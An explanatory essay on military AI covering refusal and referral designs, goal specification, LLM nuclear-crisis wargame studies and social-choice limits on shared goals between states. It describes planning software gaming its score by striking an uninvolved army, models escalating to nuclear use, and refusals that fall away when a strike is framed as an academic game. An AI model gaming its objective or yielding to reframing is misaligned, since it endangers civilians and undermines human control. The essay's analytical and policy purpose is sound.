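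These proposals rest on argument, since nobody has yet attempted such a coup. Their historical premise is sound, as Moscow in 1991 illustrates, but it is uncertain how soon software could replace enough people to matter.

### Refuse, refer or record

Software refuses an instruction under conditions that its developers create through training or a separate program, so its refusal differs from a soldier's disobedience. Developers could instead have the system send the instruction to a second authority, or carry it out and keep a record that the person giving the order cannot erase.

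| Design | Unlawful order | Lawful order wrongly judged unlawful | Enemy who knows the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Stops it, if the software has the true facts | Blocks a legitimate action | Fakes the trigger and disarms the weapon |
| Refer to a second authority | Stops it, if the authority is independent and says no | Delays the action | Causes delays and floods the authority with cases |
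| Comply and record | Does not stop it, but may expose the culprit | Lets the action go ahead | Gains no protection from the attack |

Suppose a force gives its software 10,000 instructions in a year, ten of them unlawful. The software detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it refuses outright every instruction it flags, it blocks nine crimes and about 100 lawful actions, so around 92% of its refusals are mistakes. A stricter test that reacts only to flagrant crimes might stop five of the ten and block a single lawful instruction. Soldiers' legal duty to refuse orders is narrow for a similar reason, since an army could not function if they refused every order that looked doubtful.

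Referral makes the broader test practical. At ten minutes each, the roughly 109 doubtful cases would take about 18 hours of work over the year. If the delay did no harm and the second authority judged every case correctly, the force would avoid nine crimes and lose no legitimate action. A gun defending a base cannot wait ten minutes, so referral suits planned attacks and operations at home much better than missile defence.

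The second authority also has to be independent of the person who gave the order. A captain's unlawful order could go to a military lawyer in another command. Referring a president's order to surround Congress to the defence secretary would not help, because the president can dismiss the defence secretary. It would have to go to someone in another branch of government, such as a judge, but the plotters might already have arrested that person. In this one case outright refusal looks better, even though the software could mistake a lawful deployment to protect Congress for an attack on it.

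Recording orders is the least disruptive design, and it could deter ordinary abuses, because a commander who expects an investigator to read an order may not give it. But a record cannot help people a strike has already killed, and the leaders of a successful coup would control the courts. The record also has to reach someone who can act on it. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. Crowell & Moring explain that contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A supplier's log might therefore never reach Congress, so a copy should go directly to an inspector general or a committee.

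An enemy could exploit a refusal that depends on something visible. If a munition never attacks a vehicle marked with a red cross, an enemy may paint red crosses on missile launchers, which would be a war crime but would work. If the munition instead refers such cases to a person, that person could compare the vehicle with other intelligence, though fifty painted trucks arriving at once could be too many to check. Keeping the exact triggers secret helps only until the enemy notices which vehicles survive.

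The person giving the order can deceive the software too. A commander could enter a full apartment block as an empty barracks, or divide an unlawful operation into steps that each look harmless. The hackers who passed off their intrusion as a defensive exercise used the first trick. Anyone who controls the model could also retrain it to comply. The software's ability to refuse therefore needs some of the protection that nuclear weapons have, such as a rule that two people from different organisations must approve any change to the model.

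Under a sensible arrangement, the software would refuse orders to commit any of a short list of flagrant crimes, refer other doubtful orders when there is time, and record everything. The armed forces could test it by planting invented unlawful orders in exercises, and measure how often it blocked lawful ones. But under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the law, a company that built in such refusals without the Pentagon's agreement would risk the same exclusion as Anthropic, so either the Pentagon would have to ask for the refusals or Congress would have to require them.

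## Why is it hard to give a military system the right goal?

A system that refuses every unlawful order can still do great harm by following a lawful one, because the order may leave out part of what the person giving it wanted. Goal specification means turning what people want into an objective or set of limits that a system can follow. Officers do something similar when they write orders, but they can expect subordinates to know roughly why the orders exist, while a program that maximises a number has only that number to guide it.

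### From a political aim to a score

Suppose a militia in a neighbouring country keeps firing missiles at a port, and the government orders its armed forces to stop attacks on the port. The government wants cargo ships to come and go safely, and it wants to avoid a war with the neighbour, whose army has stayed out of the fighting. Neither wish is in the order. Read literally, the order would allow the armed forces to close the port, since an empty harbour gives the militia little to attack.

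The cabinet therefore writes a fuller political objective, that shipping should be safe within three months without a wider war. This is better, but some ministers would pay the militia to stop, while others would rather risk a war than pay, and both groups can interpret the objective as supporting their position.

The commander turns the objective into a statement of intent, which tells subordinates an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about, so that they can improvise when the plan fails. The commander writes that the force will destroy the militia's ability to fire at the port so that shipping can resume. The statement no longer mentions negotiation, because the commander has no authority to negotiate. If the militia offered a truce, a thoughtful officer would still call headquarters before attacking, because the officer knows what the operation is for.

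The rules of engagement, which come next, permit attacks on missile launchers within 100 km of the port and forbid attacks within 500 metres of a school or hospital. The forces now know which attacks they may make, but the rules give almost no guidance on which of these would make the port safer.

Finally, engineers give the planning software a score to maximise:

score = launchers destroyed − 0.5 × expected civilian deaths.

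The software compares two plans that comply with the rules. Plan A attacks the militia's eight launchers. Plan B also attacks 22 launchers in the same area that belong to the neighbour's army, which nobody had in mind when they drafted the rules.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed | 8 | 30 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 2 | 6 |
| Score | 7 | 27 |
| Attacks on the port each week (10 before the operation) | 1 | 25 |

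The software would choose Plan B, which scores almost four times as much but brings the neighbour's army into the war. It would meet the written target and break no rule, so this would not be a malfunction.

A score like this has other loopholes. If the program earns a point for each launcher destroyed over a whole year, it has no reason to attack the workshop that builds them, because every new launcher is a chance to earn another point. The militia could set out plywood decoys, and destroying one would earn a point if the damage-assessment software mistook it for a launcher. People exploit such measures too. American commanders in Vietnam treated the number of enemy dead as a sign of progress, and some units inflated their counts or included dead civilians.

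Engineers score the software on launchers destroyed because they can count them the next morning. They could score it on attacks on the port instead, but those also depend on the militia's supplies, the weather and decisions in the neighbour's capital, so it could take months to learn which strikes had helped. They could also subtract points for widening the war, but someone would then have to estimate how likely each strike is to widen it and decide how many destroyed launchers would offset a wider war.

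### Why the law resists a formula

The law of armed conflict limits what a military system may attack, but it is hard to program because a target's legal status can change with the circumstances. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Additional Protocol I defines a military objective partly by its use and by the advantage that destroying it would bring in the circumstances at the time. A dockside crane that unloads grain in the morning may unload missiles at night. Image recognition can identify the crane but may not reveal how it is being used. A civilian also loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier who surrenders gains it.

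The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, but the 0.5 in the software's score makes two civilian deaths equal to one launcher. Launchers vary in military value. One may hold a fuelled missile aimed at a ferry, and another may have broken down months ago. Destroying the militia's last working launcher would end the attacks, while destroying one of thirty might change nothing. Any fixed exchange rate will therefore be too permissive for some strikes and too strict for others.

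Armed forces put numbers on civilian harm. US forces have at times used a "non-combatant casualty value", a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior commander. Whoever reviews the strike must still judge whether it is lawful. A strike below the threshold can still be unlawful if the target has no military value. Numbers are useful, though, because a lawyer can read a written number and object to it, whereas a commander's private sense of what is excessive is much harder to challenge.

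*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts the casualty value to measure how much civilian harm language models accept. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models targeted some civilian objects, with Llama averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Higher stakes can justify accepting more harm, so the rise does not prove that the later strikes were disproportionate. But a military staff that bought one of these models would also be accepting a trade-off between civilian harm and military gain that nobody had written down and that could shift during the crisis.

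### Maximise, limit or ask

A designer who cannot write a complete objective could rely on fixed limits, such as the 100 km boundary. Limits are easier to check than a score, and a simple monitor can enforce some of them. The designer also does not have to weigh civilian lives against launchers in every case. However, limits do not cover what the designer failed to foresee, and a program that maximises a score will go right up to a limit if that raises its score. For example, if attacks are forbidden within 500 metres of a school, the program may still attack a target 501 metres away.

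Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed another approach in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine would aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, since someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something they did not want.

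The benefit of asking can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a strike has a probability *p* of helping, which is worth *g* points, and otherwise does harm that costs *b* points. If an officer always knows which it would be, then

value of asking = the smaller of *pg* and (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose the software estimates that a strike has a 90% chance of helping, which gains 10 points, and a 10% chance of drawing in the neighbour's army, which loses 50. Attacking without asking gains 9 − 5 = 4 points on average. Asking the officer first gains 9 on average, because the officer approves the strike only when it would help. The software should therefore ask unless the delay would lose more than 5 points.

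The three designs would treat four launchers near the port differently:

| Launcher | Maximise the score | Fixed limits | Ask when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the militia and fired last night | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Belongs to the neighbour's army, 80 km away | Attacks | Attacks, because no rule mentions the army | Asks, if it can tell whose launcher it is |
| Belongs to the militia, 120 km away and about to fire | Attacks | Holds fire | Asks, if there is time |
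| Belongs to the militia, which offered a truce an hour ago | Attacks | Attacks | Asks, if its data include the offer |

Russell's design handles the unforeseen cases best, but only if the software is uncertain about the right things. If the software wrongly put the chance of drawing in the army at 0.1%, the value of asking would fall to 0.05 points and it would almost never ask. The officer's answers also have to be reliable. If the officer were wrong 40% of the time, asking would be worth 3.4 points, less than attacking without asking. Jamming can also make it impossible to ask.

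In war, it is also unclear whose preferences count. Russell's principle covers everyone the machine affects, but an army's software serves one side. Even on that side, the ministers disagreed about paying the militia, so an officer who answered the software's question would be settling a dispute the cabinet had left open. Russell campaigns against autonomous weapons and did not propose his design for them. The research behind it consists mainly of mathematical models and simple laboratory tasks. Of the three designs, combining fixed limits with a duty to ask about doubtful cases within them looks the most practical, because the limits still hold when the software is confident but wrong.

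### Turning a commander's intent into weights

In *Losing the Loop*, Elise Annett and James Giordano warned that software can frame a commander's choice before the commander makes it. Their opinion essay in Breaking Defense, *Synthesized Command & Control*, offers a remedy. They would build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that apply to everything it does, because requiring approval of every step leading up to the commander's choice would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They call this Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm.

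Their model borrows from signal processing, where engineers separate a sound into low and high frequencies. In the model, low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives, while high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A function A(*f*) describes how strongly the system acts at each frequency, and a weighting function W(*f*) strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. The result is the system's actual behaviour, S(*f*). They also plan to use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that authority can shift gradually between person and machine.

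Deciding the weights beforehand would have real advantages at the port. Commanders could discuss them calmly, and investigators could see later who chose them.

How fast something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. A truce offer or an ambulance stopping beside a launcher is a sudden, local change, and either should halt an attack. A filter that damped quick reactions to keep the mission steady could also damp the response to these events, while one that amplified quick reactions could make the system overreact to a false alarm. The essay does not explain how to tell such events from false alarms, or how a commander would turn "without a wider war" into a weight. It also defines S(*f*) inconsistently, as the system's behaviour in the text and as a set of supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption.

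The essay reports no prototype, trial or data, so there is no evidence yet that SYNTHComm works. An armed force could test the idea cheaply by giving several commanders the same written intent and asking each to set the weights. If their systems then chose different plans for the port, the weights would not have conveyed the intent reliably.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models seem to offer a way to avoid stating the goal in numbers, because they can take it as sentences. Someone could type that shipping must be kept safe without causing a wider war. The Pentagon has moved in this direction with Thunderforge, a project that uses language models to draft operational plans and run automated wargames. It chose Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril for the project in March 2025. Researchers have tried to find out what such models do when given a country to lead.

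Much of the later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model ran eight simulated countries, which chose among 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 simulations. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a step such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

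No model significantly de-escalated over the two weeks, and all of them built up their armed forces. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and about one in 500 of its actions was nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. About 7% of the actions by GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, were nuclear attacks. It explained one of them with "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept, and companies have long since replaced these models.

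Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users could control much of this escalation themselves. They repeated the conflict-free scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Removing almost all randomness from its output cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

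Their remedy is easy to apply and worth using, but they tested it on one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A government that never escalated might also never make the port safe. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve the score, other words can presumably raise it. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a draft study, eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played out a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the researchers primed them with coercion.

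### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more recent models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states across 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

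At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the game's rule for random accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

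GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

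The game's scoring matters at least as much as the models. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would usually have lost territory. The models that escalated were pursuing the target the game set, much as the port software did when it chose Plan B. No people played the game, so it is unknown whether they would have shown more restraint under the same rules.

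### Single decisions and their wording

Models look far more restrained when they answer one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

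GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference between them cannot come only from the choice of models. Part of it comes from the number of decisions in each game. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. The remaining gap between 47% and 95% probably comes from the scoring and from two players reacting to each other.

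Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear policies, but different answers to the same question are harder to defend.

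The list of options shaped the answers too. In a small follow-up, the researchers let the models reject every option and propose their own. On arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, the models did this in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions, which the original list had left out.

Even the language of a question can change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models decide the last round of a crisis and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine made a choice when the same decision was framed as a move in an academic game. A refusal that depends on wording would be a weak check,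 because a user could get an answer by rephrasing the question.

### Comparison with human experts

It is hard to tell whether a model's reckless choices come from the model or the scenario without seeing how humans play the same scenario. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had 214 national security experts play a US–China crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams. It then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of experts playing the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

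Players could choose among 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often chose to let an AI weapon select targets automatically. The simulated discussions lacked the disagreement of a real meeting. Describing every player as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the outcome.

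The president in the game had three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more, but they chose to hold fire less often. These responses may be consistent with the list, which ranks protecting service members above avoiding escalation. But a president who included the third priority to calm the crisis would have got more firing from GPT-3.5, not less.

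### From simulations to fielded systems

One strong objection to drawing military conclusions from these games is that much of the AI now used in targeting does narrower work, such as finding vehicles in drone footage. That software cannot threaten a neighbour or refuse a truce, and a language model's decisions while playing a president do not show how often targeting software mistakes a farmer's truck for a launcher. The games also tested general-purpose models under invented rules, with no staff to question their choices. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, accept that it is debatable how far such results apply to real operations, but think they show that general-purpose models do not automatically become restrained when the stakes are high.

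The objection is convincing against using the rates as forecasts. Payne's tournament does not show that a planning tool would recommend nuclear weapons in 95% of crises. The objection is less convincing against the finding that small changes in the set-up alter what models choose, because several teams found this with different models and games. Planning tools such as Thunderforge also resemble the systems in these experiments much more than a program that recognises trucks does. Jensen and colleagues note that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the ones they tested, and recommend evaluating each system separately.

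In the port example, staff could give the planning tool twenty slightly different wordings of the order, some with a deadline and some without. If the tool proposed Plan A in 13 runs and Plan B in seven, the order would not have made clear whether to attack the neighbour's army. An officer who ran the tool once would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing Plan B, and nothing on the screen would show that the tool usually recommended Plan A.

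## Could rival states accept the same goals?

A government that struggles to state its own goal will find it even harder to share one with an ally or an enemy. How much the states have to agree on depends on how they use the AI system.

Allies may operate one system together. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for its headquarters, where officers from many countries work together. Rivals are more likely to run separate systems under common rules, such as a ban on letting software attack the other side's missile-warning satellites. They could also rely on one system they designed together, such as a network of drones and cameras that monitors a ceasefire.

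Allied officers can argue over a doubtful target when one comes up. Rivals with separate systems only have to agree on what those systems must not do. But a joint system that makes choices for both sides, such as which border to watch when there are too few drones to watch both, must be given instructions that both governments accept.

### Combining rankings

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn the rankings of individuals into one consistent ranking for the group. To show the problem, he imagined three voters choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers cold war, then hot war, then disarmament, and the third prefers hot war, then disarmament, then cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer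 hot war to disarmament, so majority voting does not produce a consistent ranking.

Arrow then set out the conditions a better rule would have to meet. It must produce a consistent group ranking whatever the members' own rankings are. If a member comes to like an option more, that option must not fall in the group's ranking as a result. The group's choice between two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. No member may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail, and no part of the group's ranking may be fixed regardless of what the members want. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions.

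To follow Arrow's proof for two members, suppose that states A and B must choose whether to demilitarise a border zone, patrol it jointly or divide it. Suppose also that the rule sides with A whenever A prefers demilitarising to patrols and B disagrees. Let A rank the options demilitarise, patrol, divide, and let B rank them patrol, divide, demilitarise. The rule puts demilitarising above patrols because it sides with A, and patrols above division because both states do. It must therefore put demilitarising above division, although B disagrees, so A also wins this dispute. By repeating the step with other rankings, Arrow shows that A would win every dispute and so be a dictator.

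To avoid a dictator, the rule has to treat every dispute as a tie, but this leads to a contradiction. Suppose A still prefers demilitarising, then patrols, then division, while B now prefers division, then demilitarising, then patrols. Both states prefer demilitarising to patrols, so the rule must rank it higher. They disagree about patrols and division, so those two tie, and demilitarising must therefore rank above division. But the states also disagree about demilitarising and division, so those two should tie as well.

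Arrow's theorem leaves open the possibility that two particular states can agree. If their rankings are similar enough, the contradiction never arises, and Arrow thought this was the solution. But the theorem does mean that designers could not give a joint system a rule of this kind that was certain to work whatever the two governments later wanted.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that rank every pair of options, so it does not apply to a treaty that bans an act only when both states want it banned and leaves everything else open. The theorem also assumes that the rule leaves out how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, and other economists have tried to use that information.

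### Adding up utilities

A utility is a number that measures how much someone values an outcome, on a scale that also predicts which gambles they would accept. John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), started from a group whose members all maximise their expected utility, and assumed that the group does too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that his framework also has everyone agree on the probabilities. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

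group utility = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂.

Suppose that A and B share a fleet of surveillance drones, and each cares most about its own border.

| Where the drones fly | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A's border only | 10 | 0 |
| Both borders | 6 | 6 |
| B's border only | 0 | 10 |

With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 5, 6 and 5, so the drones cover both borders. If A's weight rises above 0.6, all the drones go to A's border. B can therefore lose everything it wanted from the system through a modest change in the weights.

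Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights, so the states have to bargain over them. Even "equal" weights mean little, because each state's scale is arbitrary. If B doubled all its numbers, its preferences would be the same, but the system would send every drone to its border. B therefore has a reason to exaggerate. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, warns that a state could also overstate how well it would do without a deal to get a larger weight. He notes that two nations would be unlikely to agree to a policy that serves one and ignores the other, even though it counts as efficient because any change that helped the neglected side would make the favoured side worse off.

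### When the two sides expect different things

Rival governments often disagree about facts as well as aims. Each may think its own army would win, or that the other is about to attack. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They proved that if the group respects unanimous beliefs and never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another, it must take its beliefs from a single member.

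The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995. He considered an observer who combines the members' preferences while following the same principles of rational choice as they do. If the observer must respect every strict preference that all members share, they have to copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under a slightly stricter version of this requirement, the observer cannot combine the preferences consistently.

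In an example by Gilboa and his co-authors, two gentlemen consider a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure he will win. At exactly 85%, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer the duel, although they can't both be right about their chances. Someone who thought them evenly matched would expect each to get 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

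Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people prefer the same option for reasons that contradict each other. He argues that such agreement gives an outsider no reason to endorse the choice. Gilboa and colleagues accept his argument and count unanimity only where a group's members agree on the probabilities. The group can then use a weighted average of its members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities.

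Averaging can also mislead, as Mongin illustrates with an urn of black and white balls. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then estimate the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Suppose 1% of the balls are white and both people happen to draw one. Each thinks the other almost certainly drew black, and so puts the probability of an even number at 1%. The average is also 1%, but they drew two white balls, so the number is in fact even. Two intelligence services that gave a joint system their estimates but kept their sources secret could mislead it in the same way.

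Economists continue to look for better rules. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can stay rational as evidence arrives if it adds its members' values and combines their probabilities by a kind of multiplication. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that when people hold a range of probabilities instead of one exact figure, a variant of the unanimity principle can conflict with respecting their tastes, even if they all share the same range. This work cannot settle which rule two governments should adopt, because each rule drops a condition that one of them might insist on.

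### A deal that rewards the better forecaster

Critch approached the problem from the parties' side and asked what two players with different beliefs would want from a machine that acts for both. He had in mind nations, "allies or adversaries", that might otherwise race to build separate military systems. He proved that an efficient policy must judge each player's interests by that player's own beliefs. It must also shift weight over time towards whoever better predicts what the machine observes:

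new weight ∝ old weight × probability the player gave to what happened.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights for their shared drones. A thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a militia will attack within a month, and B puts it at 0.2. The militia attacks. A's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If A predicted the next event equally well, the weights would be about 0.94 and 0.06. If B predicted it better by the same margin, they would return to 0.5 each.

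With a weight of 0.8, A gets all the drones. If no attack had come, B would have got them. Beforehand, both states prefer this arrangement to sharing the drones, which would give each of them only 6. A expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the arrangement, and B also expects 8, because B is 80% sure that there will be no attack.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a similar example in which no fixed weights do as well as a bet. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects a value of 27. A robot with fixed weights would either halve the cake, for 20 each, or favour the same person whatever the colour.

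Once the attack has settled the bet, B gets nothing from the shared fleet. If B could get a value of 4 by flying a few drones of its own, it would have a reason to leave, and A would lose a system it had come to rely on. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the bets have been settled.

The states could make a smaller bet. If A wins, the drones could cover both borders two-thirds of the time and only A's border the rest of the time. B would get 4, as much as it could get alone, and A would get about 7.3. If the same terms apply when B wins, each state expects about 6.7 beforehand, which is less than the 8 they expected from the full bet but still more than 6. The loser also no longer gains by leaving, though the terms would have to change if its alternatives improved.

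A deeper objection is that the deal, like the duel, appeals to both sides only because they disagree. A and B hold different beliefs about the militia, and at least one of them is wrong. If the true chance of an attack is one in two, the full bet gives each state 5 on average, so both would have done better to share. Critch assumes that the states know each other's beliefs and have kept their own after hearing the other's case. This is a strong assumption about governments that hide their intelligence from each other. In a conflict, a state may also be able to cause the event it bet on. A could provoke the militia into attacking, or feed the drones' sensors false signs of an attack, to gain the extra weight.

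Critch's theorem is mathematically sound, and it exposes a flaw in any treaty that fixes the weights once and expects both sides to remain content. It is much less promising as a design for rivals, because it turns every dispute over an observation into a dispute over who controls the system.

### Why a limit is easier to accept

A shared limit is a prohibition or condition that parties accept even though their goals differ. For example, two states at war can both prefer that neither attacks the other's power grid. Each state only has to judge whether it gains more from the enemy's restraint than it loses by its own.

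Suppose rival states A and B are considering a ban on attacking each other's power grids. A would gain 8 from having its own grid left alone and lose 3 from leaving B's alone. B would gain 5 and lose 4. Both would be better off with the ban. To accept it, they don't need to measure their gains in common units, decide whose gains matter more, or agree on who should win the war.

Britain and Germany accepted a limit of this kind in the Second World War. Both had large stocks of poison gas, whose use in war the Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans, and neither used it against the other's forces. Fear of retaliation was probably a stronger reason than the treaty. Japan used gas in China, which had little means of retaliating in kind. Likewise, if A had no way to harm B's power grid, B would gain nothing from A's restraint, and the ban would need a basis other than mutual benefit.

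A limit is still fragile if states accept it because they make opposite predictions. In another of Mongin's examples, everyone in a small country wants a bridge to its neighbour, some because they hope it will transform their way of life and others because they are sure it won't. Two armies might likewise accept a pause in drone attacks because each expects to rearm faster than the other. When it becomes clear which of them was right, the slower one will want to end the pause. Different values need not make a limit fragile. If one state spares hospitals because its religion demands it and the other because it wants its own hospitals spared, neither need ever turn out to be mistaken.

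States may still have to bargain over limits. If B lost 6 by leaving A's power grid alone, it would refuse the ban unless A gave up something in return. A shared limit is easier to negotiate than a shared goal, but it is no easier to enforce, because each state would do best if it broke the ban while the other complied.

### What allies keep for themselves

Allies should find it easier than rivals to share goals, but even they seldom hand over decisions on the use of force completely. Governments that send troops to a coalition often attach national caveats, which restrict where the troops may go and what they may do. In Afghanistan, NATO commanders had to work around dozens of them. Germany, for instance, kept most of its soldiers in the north, which was calmer for much of the war.

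The practice extends to equipment that allies own together. NATO members jointly own a fleet of radar aircraft with multinational crews. When NATO began operations over Libya in 2011, Germany stayed in the alliance but withdrew its crew members, and the other countries kept the aircraft flying. The allies disagreed about when to fight even though they shared ownership of the aircraft, a budget and a command.

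Caveats meant to prevent the wrongful use of force can also prevent its justified use, which can lead to deaths. During riots in Kosovo in March 2004, in which nineteen people died, NATO peacekeepers failed to protect many Serb homes and churches, partly because some governments had barred their troops from controlling crowds.

A coalition that shares targeting software must also decide whether one member's restriction should bind everyone. Suppose five allies each object to 10% of proposed targets, independently of one another. If any ally can veto a target, only about 59% of targets will remain approved. If each ally's objection applies only to its own forces, nearly every target will have at least one ally willing to attack it.

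The second rule is closer to how coalitions often work. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its members from using these weapons, which scatter many small bombs, but lets them fight alongside countries that have not joined. After NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, the French defence ministry complained in a report that the United States had run some operations outside the alliance's procedures.

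When a national caveat bars one ally's aircraft from attacking a target, human planners have to notice that another ally's aircraft could do it. Software that assigns aircraft to targets would find the substitute every time, because it would treat the caveat as one more scheduling constraint. This may satisfy a government that wants only to keep its own pilots out of the attack. A government that wants to protect the people at the target needs a veto over the attack itself, or at least a rule that the software must report whenever it passes a refused target to another country.

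Coalition practice therefore only partly supports the case for limits over goals. States with different limits can fight together for years, and each state's limits change what its own forces do. But a national restriction binds only the state that adopts it, so the people at the target may be no safer.

### Shared words and disputed cases

Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and most accept that attacks must be directed only at military objectives, but they sometimes disagree about what counts as one. The United States holds that objects that help sustain the enemy's war effort can be military objectives, such as oil that an armed group sells to pay for its fighting. In November 2015 American aircraft began destroying the lorries that carried oil for Islamic State in Syria. The ICRC and many legal scholars reject the American view because they consider the link between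 selling oil and military action too remote.

Suppose rival states A and B agree that their targeting software will attack only military objectives, and each has its own lawyers translate "military objectives" into code. A's software counts an oil export terminal as a military objective, but B's does not. If A destroys B's terminal, A thinks it has kept the agreement and B thinks A has broken it. B may then retaliate by attacking something that A considers protected.

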